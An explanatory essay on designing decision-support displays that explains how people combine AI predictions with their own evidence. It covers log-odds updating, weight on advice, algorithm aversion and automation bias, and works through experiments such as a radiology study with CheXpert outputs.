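# Designing decision-support displays that correct for the evidence people underweight when they combine AI and human judgement

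## Combining an AI's signal with one's own: the basic ideas

A decision-support display is the part of a computer system that shows evidence to someone making a decision, such as a doctor reading a scan, a recruiter going through applications or a planner forecasting demand. Many such displays now include the output of an AI system, usually a prediction or a probability, which the person is free to follow or not. The person has to form one judgement from the AI's output and whatever they know or see themselves. Experiments show that people often give one of these two sources too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two partners alone. A designer therefore needs to know which evidence people underweight in a given task, and whether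 changing the display would correct it.

Chest X-rays make a good running example. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read past cases on an interface much like the one they use at work. In one condition, radiologists saw the X-ray and the probability that a given abnormality was present, as computed by an image classifier called CheXpert. They moved a slider to their own probability and then recommended for or against treatment or follow-up. In other conditions, the screen also showed the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), whereas CheXpert uses only the image. The history matters because a cloudy area on an X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. Pus after pneumonia is the likely explanation if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes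 more likely if there is no cough.

A *signal* is evidence about the question to be decided, so the cloudy area, the cough and CheXpert's probability are all signals. The cough is also *private information*, which is predictive information that the person has and the AI does not use. The *weight* of a signal is how far it moves the final judgement relative to how far it should. *Underweighting* a signal means letting it move the judgement less than its accuracy and novelty justify.

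The usual standard for how people should combine an AI's signal with their own is the *Bayesian benchmark*, which is the judgement of someone who knows how reliable each signal is and how the signals overlap, and who combines them by the rules of probability. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) lists what this person would have to know: the AI's reliability, their own expertise, when they and the AI tend to agree, and which of them is more likely to be right in which circumstances. Hardly anyone at a workstation knows all this. The benchmark is a standard for evaluating judgements, not a description of how people reason.

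### Odds, log-odds and the rule for independent signals

The arithmetic is easier with odds than with probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 75% is odds of 3 to 1, 50% is 1 to 1 and 10% is 1 to 9. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

The strength of a piece of evidence has a natural measure on this scale, the likelihood ratio. It is the number of times more often the evidence turns up when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. Bayes' rule then says that the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Most researchers take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. For two signals that are independent, in a sense explained below, the rule is:

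*final log-odds = prior log-odds + log-odds from one's own evidence + log-odds from the AI's evidence*

Suppose the prior odds of an abnormality are 1 to 1. The radiologist's own reading is evidence of 3 to 1 in favour of an abnormality, and the AI's output is evidence of 9 to 1 against. Multiplying these gives odds of 1 × 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, or a 25% probability of an abnormality. The equivalent sum in natural logarithms is 0 + 1.10 − 2.20 = −1.10.

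Whether to act on a 25% probability depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist should act when the odds of an abnormality exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%, so this patient should get a follow-up even though the abnormality is probably absent.

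With an even prior, an AI output of 10% corresponds to evidence of 9 to 1 against an abnormality. With any other prior, the odds implied by the output differ from the strength of the evidence, which is easy to overlook when reading a screen. Suppose one patient in ten has the abnormality, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, and a well-calibrated AI gives a probability of 50%. The image has raised the odds ninefold, which is evidence of 9 to 1 in favour, even though an output of 50% can look uninformative. If the radiologist has independently arrived at 50% as well, the correct combined odds are 1/9 × 9 × 9, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%, whereas averaging the two percentages gives 50%.

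Independence here means independence given the true answer. Among patients who have the abnormality, knowing the radiologist's reading should not help predict the AI's output, and the same should hold among patients who do not have it. An example from Amin and colleagues shows how much this condition matters. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who do not. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%, because each multiplies the odds by 70. But if the second flag repeats the first because both came from the same feature of the same image, the probability stays at 6.5%. Most real pairs of signals fall between these extremes.

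People depart from the rule, and weights describe how. Agarwal and colleagues follow a model by the economist David Grether, in which the person multiplies the log-odds from the AI's evidence by one number, *b*, and the log-odds from their own information by another, *d*. Both numbers are 1 for the Bayesian benchmark. Here is the 25% example again, for a reader who gives their own evidence its full weight:

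| Weight on the AI's evidence (*b*) | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 (Bayesian benchmark) | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The last row is the AI's own probability. A radiologist who copies the AI's 10% ignores their own evidence and gets the same result as if they had given the AI one and a half times its proper weight.

### The weight on advice

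Many decisions turn on a quantity and not on a yes or no, and for these researchers use a simpler measure. Suppose a hospital planner expects 200 admissions next week, sees a forecast of 260 from an AI system and settles on 215. The planner has covered 15 of the 60 admissions that separated the first estimate from the advice, so the *weight on advice* is 0.25. In general:

*weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)*

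A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 that they adopted it.

The measure comes from a three-stage experiment called the judge-advisor system, in which the participant gives a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The first estimate has to come before the advice because otherwise the experimenter can't tell which part of the final answer was the participant's own. The design also works for yes-or-no questions. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction about them and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and gave their prediction and confidence again. Since a yes-or-no answer can't move part of the way towards the advice, the experimenter looks at who switched answers and whose confidence changed.

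*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people tended to weight their own opinion more heavily than an adviser's. More recent figures look similar. In the forecasting experiment from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight on advice was 0.38 for an "enterprise" AI, 0.41 for a "personal" AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

Whether a weight of 0.4 on the AI's advice is too low depends on how accurate the AI is relative to the person. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. For two equally accurate sources, that is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the size of the person's, its error variance is a quarter of theirs and the best weight is 0.8, so a person at 0.4 gives the advice half the weight they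 should. If the AI's error variance is one and a half times the person's, 0.4 is exactly right. Judging whether a person underweights advice therefore requires measuring the accuracy of both sources.

The ratio is also unreliable when the advice lies close to the first estimate, because the denominator is then tiny and the ratio can take extreme values. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* therefore leaves out gaps of less than five units and cuts the remaining ratios off at 0 and 1. The estimated weight also depends on the method of calculation. For the personal AI, fitting one weight to the forecasts gave 0.55, while averaging the ratios gave 0.41.

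The weight on advice can mislead when the estimates are probabilities. Suppose a radiologist estimates a probability of 75% and an AI estimates 90%, with an even prior and independent evidence. Their odds are 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the correct combined odds are 27 to 1, or about 96%. This is higher than either estimate because the two independent pieces of evidence point the same way. The weight on advice would be 1.4, which an analyst who caps the ratio at 1 would never observe. Log-odds are the better scale for such tasks.

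### Names for the ways people get the weights wrong

**Algorithm aversion** is relying less on an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. People may refuse to use the algorithm or, as *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) adds, give it too little weight. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that the aversion was especially strong after people had seen the algorithm err, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

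**Automation bias** is relying too heavily on an automated aid. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, uses the standard definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which covers commission errors (acting on the aid's wrong advice) and omission errors (missing a problem because the aid did not flag it).

**Automation neglect** is giving an AI signal less weight than the Bayesian benchmark does, so in the model above, *b* is smaller than *d*. The term describes the measured weight, whatever the reason for it, and so covers both a person who dislikes algorithms and one who underestimates how accurate this one is.

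**Signal-dependence neglect** is treating two signals as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence, so that the shared evidence counts twice. *Correlation neglect*, the more familiar term in economics, is a special case.

"Automation bias" has two uses, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same person. In aviation and healthcare, where the term developed, researchers look for errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, for example, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than participants working without the software did. In models of belief updating, including that of Agarwal and colleagues, automation bias means that *b* is larger than *d*, i.e. the person gives the AI's signal too much weight. Someone who gives a very accurate AI its proper weight will follow it in most cases, including some where it is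 wrong. Following it in those cases is a commission error in the first sense, even though the weight was correct. Omission errors fit the updating model badly for a different reason, because a prescriber who stops checking when no alert appears has less evidence of their own, and no choice of *b* and *d* can replace the missing evidence.

The same person can move too little on an AI's signal in some cases and too much in others. Suppose a radiologist always gives the AI's evidence half weight and never considers whether it overlaps with their own. In the 25% example they end at 50%, so they have moved too little. In the next case, they see a shadow that is evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, and the AI's output is also evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, but only because of the same shadow. The AI's output adds nothing new, so the correct answer stays at 3 to 1, or 75%. The radiologist instead multiplies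 3 by the square root of 3 and arrives at 84%, nine percentage points too high.

Agarwal and colleagues found this combination in their data. The radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions overall, yet seeing the AI's probability made their assessments worse when it was in the middle of the range. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) quoted Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, describing a field "stuck between distrust and dependence". A display that led people to give the AI more weight in every case would help the imagined radiologist in the first case but do further harm in the second, where giving the AI full weight would move their estimate to 90%.

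### What a display can change

A designer controls what the person sees, in what order and in what form. The designer can put the clinical history next to the image or behind a tab, and can ask the person for a first estimate before showing the AI's probability. The designer can also present the AI's output as 50% or as "nine times the usual odds for a patient like this". These two forms may lead to quite different judgements, although they carry the same information.

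A designer cannot add information by rearranging the same evidence. Amin and colleagues make this precise by splitting the effect of AI assistance into two parts. The first is the marginal value of the AI's signal, which is the improvement a perfect user could get by combining it with what they already know. The second is the loss from imperfect use, which is subtracted from the first. When the loss is larger, the person would have decided better without the AI. Rearranging the evidence can reduce this loss, at best to zero.

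The radiology experiment shows roughly how much room that leaves. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by how well the probabilities separated patients with an abnormality from those without one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI alone scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' unaided reports scored 0.88. The radiologists may have known more than their reports contained, so the best achievable score could be somewhat higher. To get well past that, a designer would have to add a new signal to the screen, such as another test result.

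## What people underweight: the experimental evidence

A designer has to know which signal people are neglecting to reduce the loss from imperfect use. Experiments have found several candidates, some of which call for opposite corrections. People give too little weight to a colleague's opinion, or to an algorithm they have seen make a mistake. In a simulated cockpit, by contrast, people neglected their own instruments in favour of a computer's instructions. Nearly all of these errors shrink or reverse under some known condition, so a designer should check whether that condition holds in their task before correcting for the error.

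### Other people's judgement

People usually discount another person's advice in favour of their own opinion. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured the weights people gave to advice in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found this pattern, and called it egocentric discounting. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Yaniv later wrote that these participants could tell good advice from poor, but discounted both.

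The first of Yaniv's own studies gives the clearest numbers. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw another student's estimate for each event and gave a final answer, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, yet participants gave their advice an average weight of only 0.27. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the weights that would have produced the smallest errors, which averaged 0.44.

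The advice still helped a good deal. The average error fell from 56 years to 45, and when Yaniv recalculated the answers with 0.17 more weight on the advice, the error fell by only another 3 to 6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The arithmetic of averaging explains why. If both sources are right on average and their errors are independent, someone who gives the advice weight *w* when the best weight is *w\** obtains this share of the possible reduction in squared error:

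*share of the possible gain = 1 − (1 − w/w\*)²*

With an equally accurate adviser (best weight 0.5), a weight of 0.27 captures 79% of the gain. With the more accurate AI from the earlier example (best weight 0.8), it captures only 56%. Underweighting a peer therefore does fairly little harm, but the harm grows as the adviser gets more accurate. This matters for AI systems, which an organisation often buys because they are more accurate than its staff.

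Discounting depends on how much the person knows. In a second study, with 48 participants, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the participant's first estimate. The more knowledgeable half gave near, middling and distant advice weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17, so they discounted distant advice most. The less knowledgeable half gave weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, which are close to equal weighting. However, their own errors were nearly twice as large as the other half's, so the best weight for them was probably above 0.5. *Context of advice* makes the same point about experts: when the adviser is more accurate, even equal weighting counts as discounting. The pattern was less clear in a third study, where the computer generated advice by adding a fixed number of years to the participant's estimate or subtracting it, and the less knowledgeable half gave weights of 0.30 to 0.38.

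Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, and weight each opinion by the evidence they can recall for it. The alternative explanation, that people protect their pride or stick to what they have already said, fits less well because participants answered privately, were paid for accuracy and discounted advice less when they knew less. If Yaniv is right, people should also discount advice from an AI system that shows only a number, because its reasons are hidden too.

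### Algorithms, before and after they err

The best-known evidence on how people treat algorithms seems to conflict. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's future forecasts or to a human's. Some had first watched the algorithm make forecasts, which made them less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm.

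In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half the participants read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average. The weight on advice was 0.30 with the human label and 0.45 with the algorithmic one. The effect also appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. Other researchers, asked to predict the result on attraction, predicted the opposite, so designers should not rely on intuition either.

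Several differences in design explain most of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues let participants see the algorithm's mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues gave no feedback on its past performance. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the control conditions of the earlier experiments, who had not seen the algorithm perform, chose it more often than they chose the human. People therefore turned away from the algorithm because they had seen its errors, and later writers who cite the earlier experiments as proof of a general distrust of algorithms have misread them.

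The studies also compared the algorithm with different alternatives. Participants in the experiments on aversion often chose between the algorithm and their own forecast, so a preference for the human forecast could come from confidence in themselves. Logg and colleagues removed this explanation by comparing advice from an algorithm with advice from other people. When they offered 403 participants a choice, participants favoured the algorithm less strongly over their own estimate than over another person's. The human's expertise matters too. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites earlier studies in which people gave more weight to forecasts by experts than to forecasts by algorithms, while the human advice in the weight-guessing task came from ordinary participants.

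Finally, the two groups measured different things. Choosing whose forecast determines one's pay is all or nothing, whereas weight on advice can capture a partial shift toward the advice. Someone who gives an algorithm a weight of 0.45 has used it substantially, but might still pick their own estimate if forced to choose.

Both findings can also be true of the same person. The advice of 163 pounds was the average of 415 people's guesses. Averaging cancels most independent errors, so the best weight on the advice was well above 0.5 and perhaps close to 1. A participant who gave it a weight of 0.45 relied on the algorithm more than on other people, but less than its accuracy justified. The comparison with accuracy is the relevant one for a designer, because a screen that shows an AI's prediction rarely offers a choice between an algorithm and a crowd.

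Professionals may need more help using algorithmic advice than the general public does. Logg and colleagues found that experienced national security forecasters relied on it less than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate. Giving people some control over the output can help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reported that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

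### How reliable the evidence is

Besides neglecting evidence from some sources, people tend to neglect how reliable evidence is. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) compared how people weigh the extremeness of a result and the amount of data behind it. They asked students to imagine a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time when spun, without saying which side. The students then read various sets of results and said how confident they were about which side the coin favoured.

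Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both give a surplus of five, and therefore odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. The students' median answers were about 92% for the five spins and 60% for the 33. They responded to the proportion of heads, which is 100% in one case and 58% in the other, and gave far too little weight to the number of spins.

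This result also explains why older experiments had found people too cautious. In a task that the psychologist Ward Edwards made famous in the 1960s, one bag of poker chips is 70% red and another is 30% red. Someone draws 12 chips from one of the bags and gets eight red and four blue. The surplus of four red chips makes the redder bag 97% likely, but people typically answered between 70% and 80%. Griffin and Tversky's account predicts that people will adjust their estimates too little when the sample is fairly large and the proportion unremarkable, as it is here, and too much when the sample is small and striking. A doctor using a decision-support display may therefore give too much weight to an output of 97% from a model tested on few similar patients, and too little to an output of 65% from a thoroughly tested one.

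People also often neglect *base rates*, i.e. how common something is before one looks at the particular case, when they have a vivid result in front of them. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, asked 60 doctors and medical students how likely someone with a positive test result is to have a disease, given that the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. If the test catches every case, testing 1,000 people produces one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven respondents gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%.

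In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) presented problems of this kind as counts of people ("10 out of every 1,000") instead of percentages, and the share of correct answers rose from 16% to 46%. More than half of the answers were still wrong, but few other changes in wording have had so large an effect. People also do not always neglect base rates. In Edwards's task, they moved too little from their starting point of 50%.

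### What is not on the screen

People give some evidence no weight because nothing prompts them to think of it. Benjamin Enke studied this in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020). Participants estimated an unknown number from random draws. Each participant saw one draw, guessed whether the number was high or low, and then saw only the further draws that agreed with this guess. Participants knew about this selection, so they could have made a reasonable guess at the draws they did not see.

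Suppose the possible draws are 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, all equally likely, and six have taken place. Someone who sees four draws that average 130, and knows that the other two were below 100, should assume those two were about 70 each, which brings the average of all six to about 110. Enke found that a substantial share of participants instead averaged only the draws they could see, which gives 130 in this example. His further experiments suggest that many of them never thought of the missing draws. The error became less common when he simplified the calculation, which implies that people are more likely to overlook missing evidence when the rest of the task is demanding.

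Enke's participants worked with abstract numbers, so applying the results to a hospital or an office takes some extrapolation. But decision-support systems constantly select which evidence their users see. If a prescribing system alerts only for some errors, the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a prescription is safe. Similarly, a recruiter who sees only the applications that an algorithm ranked highly doesn't see the good ones it ranked low. The omission errors in the prescribing experiment mentioned earlier fit this pattern.

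### One's own evidence once a machine has spoken

Most of the results so far suggest that people would give an AI's output too little weight. The main evidence for the opposite error comes from research on automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while monitoring its gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, and the gauges always were.

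On a few occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without one missed 3%. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. These results are unusually easy to interpret because the students had perfectly reliable gauges in front of them. They should have given the aid no weight whenever it disagreed with the gauges, so we can call their choices errors without assuming anything about what they knew. In a follow-up by the same researchers, students made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

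In most real tasks a person's own evidence is fallible too, which makes the results harder to interpret. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. One group saw only correct recommendations and scored about 85%. The other group, for whom the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations, scored about 73%. Wrong recommendations therefore lowered accuracy even among trained doctors. But the gap combines the harm from the wrong recommendations with the help that the first group got from correct ones on the same cases. Separating the two would require a group without AI, and some of the errors could have occurred even if the doctors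 had given the AI the correct weight.

An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua is a popular example of the same problem. He gave 181 professional recruiters 44 job applications to assess, with a good AI, a worse AI or none. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* describes the recruiters with the better AI as spending less time on each application and following the recommendations blindly. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, went back to the working paper and calculated the accuracy of the decisions:

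| Condition | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters who blindly copied the better AI would have been about 85% accurate. They were only deciding whether to interview each applicant, so overruling the AI always either introduced a mistake or corrected one. The recruiters' actual accuracy was 74.4%, so they must have overruled correct recommendations in at least 10 or 11 of every 100 applications. If Collins's figures are right, they both looked at the applications less carefully and gave the AI too little weight. A display that urged them to trust their own judgement more might have made their decisions worse.

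However, the experiment is weak evidence for either error. Collins notes that the recruiters' accuracy was about the same in all three conditions. Recruiters with the worse AI did better than those with the better AI on the measure the paper emphasises, which takes confidence into account, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and Collins doubts it would replicate. The descriptions of the two systems differed in several words as well as in the stated accuracy, and any of these differences could have changed how hard the recruiters worked.

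A larger experiment shows more directly that effort matters. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to correct errors accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI, measured a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than people who favoured automation.

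The result on corrections comes from an experiment with random assignment, so it is good evidence that an interface can make people neglect what they see. If overruling the AI means filling in an extra form, some users will agree with it to avoid the form. The result on attitudes is a correlation, and it comes from a task where anyone who compared the figure with the table could find the mistake. Scepticism does more harm when the AI is right about something the person cannot check.

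### A recommendation with no stated strength

Many AI systems give a recommendation, such as flagging a transaction as fraudulent, without saying how strong the evidence for it is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to such recommendations. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the process that produces the recommendation.) They showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. The screen then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer.

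The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before they saw its recommendation and 66% afterwards, counting an answer as right if the probability was on the correct side of 50%. They left their answer unchanged in 79% of cases, and 32 of the 377 never changed an answer. Those 32 were initially no more accurate than everyone else. Kovach and colleagues fitted the updating model described earlier and obtained weights of *b* = 0.51 for the AI's evidence and *d* = 0.78 for the participant's own. The participants therefore showed automation neglect, as the radiologists did.

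The average weight conceals a more complicated pattern. The AI recommended "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not, so the recommendation was evidence of 2.75 to 1 in favour. Treating it as independent of what participants saw in the photograph gives a rough benchmark, which can be set beside what they did:

| First answer (probability of over 21) | Benchmark after "More likely Over 21" | What participants did |
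|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | Moved to 32% |
| 45% | 69% | Moved up by about 8 points |
| 70% | 87% | Hardly moved |

Participants gave the AI far too little weight when they were unsure, and almost none when it agreed with them. When it contradicted a near-certain first answer, they moved much further than the benchmark prescribed. That may have been sensible, because people who were right only 62% of the time were probably wrong in many cases where they felt sure. The benchmark assumes their certainty was justified, while participants may have treated the contradiction as a sign that they had misjudged the face.

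Kovach and colleagues found that a different model fitted the averages much better. In this model, people leave their answer alone if it already agrees with the recommendation. Otherwise, they move part of the way to the nearest answer that would agree, which is 50% in the simplest version. They move an estimated 56% of the way, so someone at 20% who reads "More likely Over 21" would move to about 37%, and someone at 60% would stay there. Following this rule wastes the information in agreement, because participants did not become more confident when the AI supported their answer.

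Using a variant of this model with a separate threshold for each person, Kovach and colleagues estimated how far each participant moved towards agreement when the AI contradicted them. They called this the AI weight, and it averaged 0.34. It rose by 0.034 for every ten percentage points of accuracy that the participant attributed to the AI, and fell by 0.028 for every ten points of confidence in their own first answers. Both relationships were statistically clear, and much as one would expect from the work on human advice.

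Displaying an AI's accuracy may do little to change how people use it. Kovach and colleagues told a random half of their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, which was better than most humans, and showed them its success rates for each age group next to every recommendation. After the task, these participants put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those who had received no information. The two groups also revised their answers similarly, and the informed group's final answers were no more accurate. This is what one would expect if people pay little attention to reliability. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate did give its recommendations more weight, but because the survey came after the task, some may have rated the AI highly because they had relied on it.

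The table summarises the errors and the conditions that change them. "Strong" means that the error has appeared in many experiments or under conditions that leave little doubt about the correct answer.

| Evidence | Direction of error | Condition that weakens or reverses it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's opinion | Too little weight | Less discounting by people who know little about the subject | Strong, although the cost is small when the adviser is only a peer |
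| An algorithm's forecast after visible errors | Too little weight | Being able to modify the forecast | Strong for choices between an algorithm and a human |
| Algorithmic advice without visible errors | More weight than the same advice from people, but still less than its accuracy warrants | The preference weakens against one's own estimate and among professionals | Strong for the comparison with lay advice, weaker for experts |
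| The reliability of evidence, such as sample size | Too little weight compared with extremeness | None found here; stating the AI's accuracy did not help | Strong in abstract tasks, moderate for AI recommendations |
| Base rates | Too little weight beside a vivid result | Counts in place of percentages; people can stay too close to the base rate when the evidence is a large, unremarkable sample | Strong |
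| Evidence that is out of view | Often no weight | A simpler task | Moderate, from abstract tasks |
| One's own evidence after an automated aid has spoken | Too little weight, especially when monitoring | Accountability; less effort to overrule the aid; recruiters with a good AI may have made the opposite error | Strong in the simulated cockpit, mixed for fallible human judgement |
| An AI recommendation with no stated strength | Too little weight when the person is unsure or already agrees, possibly too much when it contradicts near-certainty | More weight from people who think the AI accurate, less from people confident in their own answers | Moderate: one large experiment, with correlations for the conditions |

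## Measuring the weights people give in a particular task

People err in different directions in different tasks, so a designer needs to measure the weights in the task at hand before changing the display. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask people to judge the same cases with and without the AI's output, giving a probability each time.
2. Obtain an answer for each case that is more trustworthy than either the people or the AI.
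3. Calculate how far each signal should have moved the odds.
4. Regress the log-odds of the judgements made with the AI on the two signals.

The regression estimates the weights *b* and *d* from the updating model:

*log-odds of the judgement with the AI = b × log-odds added by the AI's signal + d × log-odds from the person's own signal*

The person's own term is the log-odds of the probability they gave without the AI, which already reflects how common they think the abnormality is. The AI's term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of its output. As before, both weights should be 1. The person underweights the AI's output if *b* is below 1 and overweights it if *b* is above 1.

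The regression needs many cases, because different pairs of weights can lead to the same judgement in a single case. In the background example (3 to 1 in favour from the radiologist, 9 to 1 against from the AI), a radiologist who gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5, *d* = 1) ends at even odds. So does one who gives the AI its full weight but treats their own evidence as if it were 9 to 1 (*b* = 1, *d* = 2). The two radiologists need different help, because the first underrates the AI and the second overrates their own reading.

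Both errors seem to occur in practice. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology experiment and another with fact-checkers. The fact-checkers sometimes overruled the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Moehring attributed this mainly to overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists' failure to respond enough came almost entirely from neglecting the AI.

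### How far the AI's signal should move the odds

Step 3 is the hardest, because the value of the AI's output depends on what the person already knows. Suppose half of all patients have an abnormality, but 75% of patients with a certain AI output do. On its own, this output multiplies the odds of an abnormality by 3, from 1:1 to 3:1. Now take only the patients with this output for whom a well-calibrated radiologist had also said 75% before seeing it. If 80% of them have the abnormality, the output has raised the odds from 3:1 to 4:1. It multiplied them by only 4/3 because the radiologist's reading already contained the rest of the evidence.

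A radiologist who answers 80% here has responded perfectly, and their *b* is 1. But an analyst who treats the two signals as independent expects the odds to triple and calculates a *b* of log(4/3)/log(3), or 0.26, which makes the correct answer look like severe underweighting. A designer should therefore calculate the AI's term both with and without assuming independence, and compare the results.

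Accounting for the overlap between the AI's output and the person's unaided judgement requires a statistical model that predicts the correct answer from both. The AI's contribution is the log-odds of this prediction minus the log-odds of the unaided judgement. Agarwal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and included an identifier for each radiologist because some read X-rays better than others.

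### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues carried out all four steps using the cases of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. In a two-by-two design, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's prediction, with the clinical history, or with both. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormal heart or central chest). Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a closing survey, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

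The 227 radiologists each took part in one of three versions:

| Radiologists | How they read the cases | Strength and weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition, none seen twice | No memory of earlier readings, but no pairs of judgements for the regression |
| 33 | 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | Pairs of judgements in varied order, but people might remember a patient |
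| 35 | 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it | Pairs of judgements with no earlier sight of the AI's output, but the effect of the AI mixes with that of a second look |

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output moved their probabilities about 18% closer to it but did not significantly change their average accuracy. With only the X-ray, their probabilities were about 23 percentage points from the reference answer, counting an absent abnormality as 0% and a present one as 100%. Adding the clinical history reduced this distance by 4%, which was statistically significant.

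Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, which offset the harm from mid-range probabilities. The AI also improved the judgements of radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the judgements of those who had been confident that nothing was there.

Underweighting the AI cannot explain these losses alone. Someone who gives their own evidence its full weight and the AI's too little adjusts their judgement in the right direction, but not far enough. Whenever the AI changes their decision, it would also have changed the decision of someone following the Bayesian benchmark, so seeing it can only help them. Agarwal and colleagues prove this formally. The losses therefore pointed to another error, and the obvious candidate was signal-dependence neglect, since the radiologists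 and the AI used the same image.

### The estimated weights

The 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI supplied 11,420 pairs of judgements. In their November 2025 revision, Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the regression, which differ in how they calculate the AI's term. The last column of the table applies the weights to the background example, where the benchmark is 25%, and leaves out the regression's constant.

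| What the AI's term takes into account | *b* | *d* | Misfit (lower is better) | Judgement in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's output alone (selected model) | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.6 | 60% |
| Overlap with the radiologist's own reading | 0.23 | 0.99 | 29.4 | 64% |
| Overlap, including the AI's and the radiologist's probabilities for other abnormalities | 0.49 | 1.02 | 28.4 | 51% |

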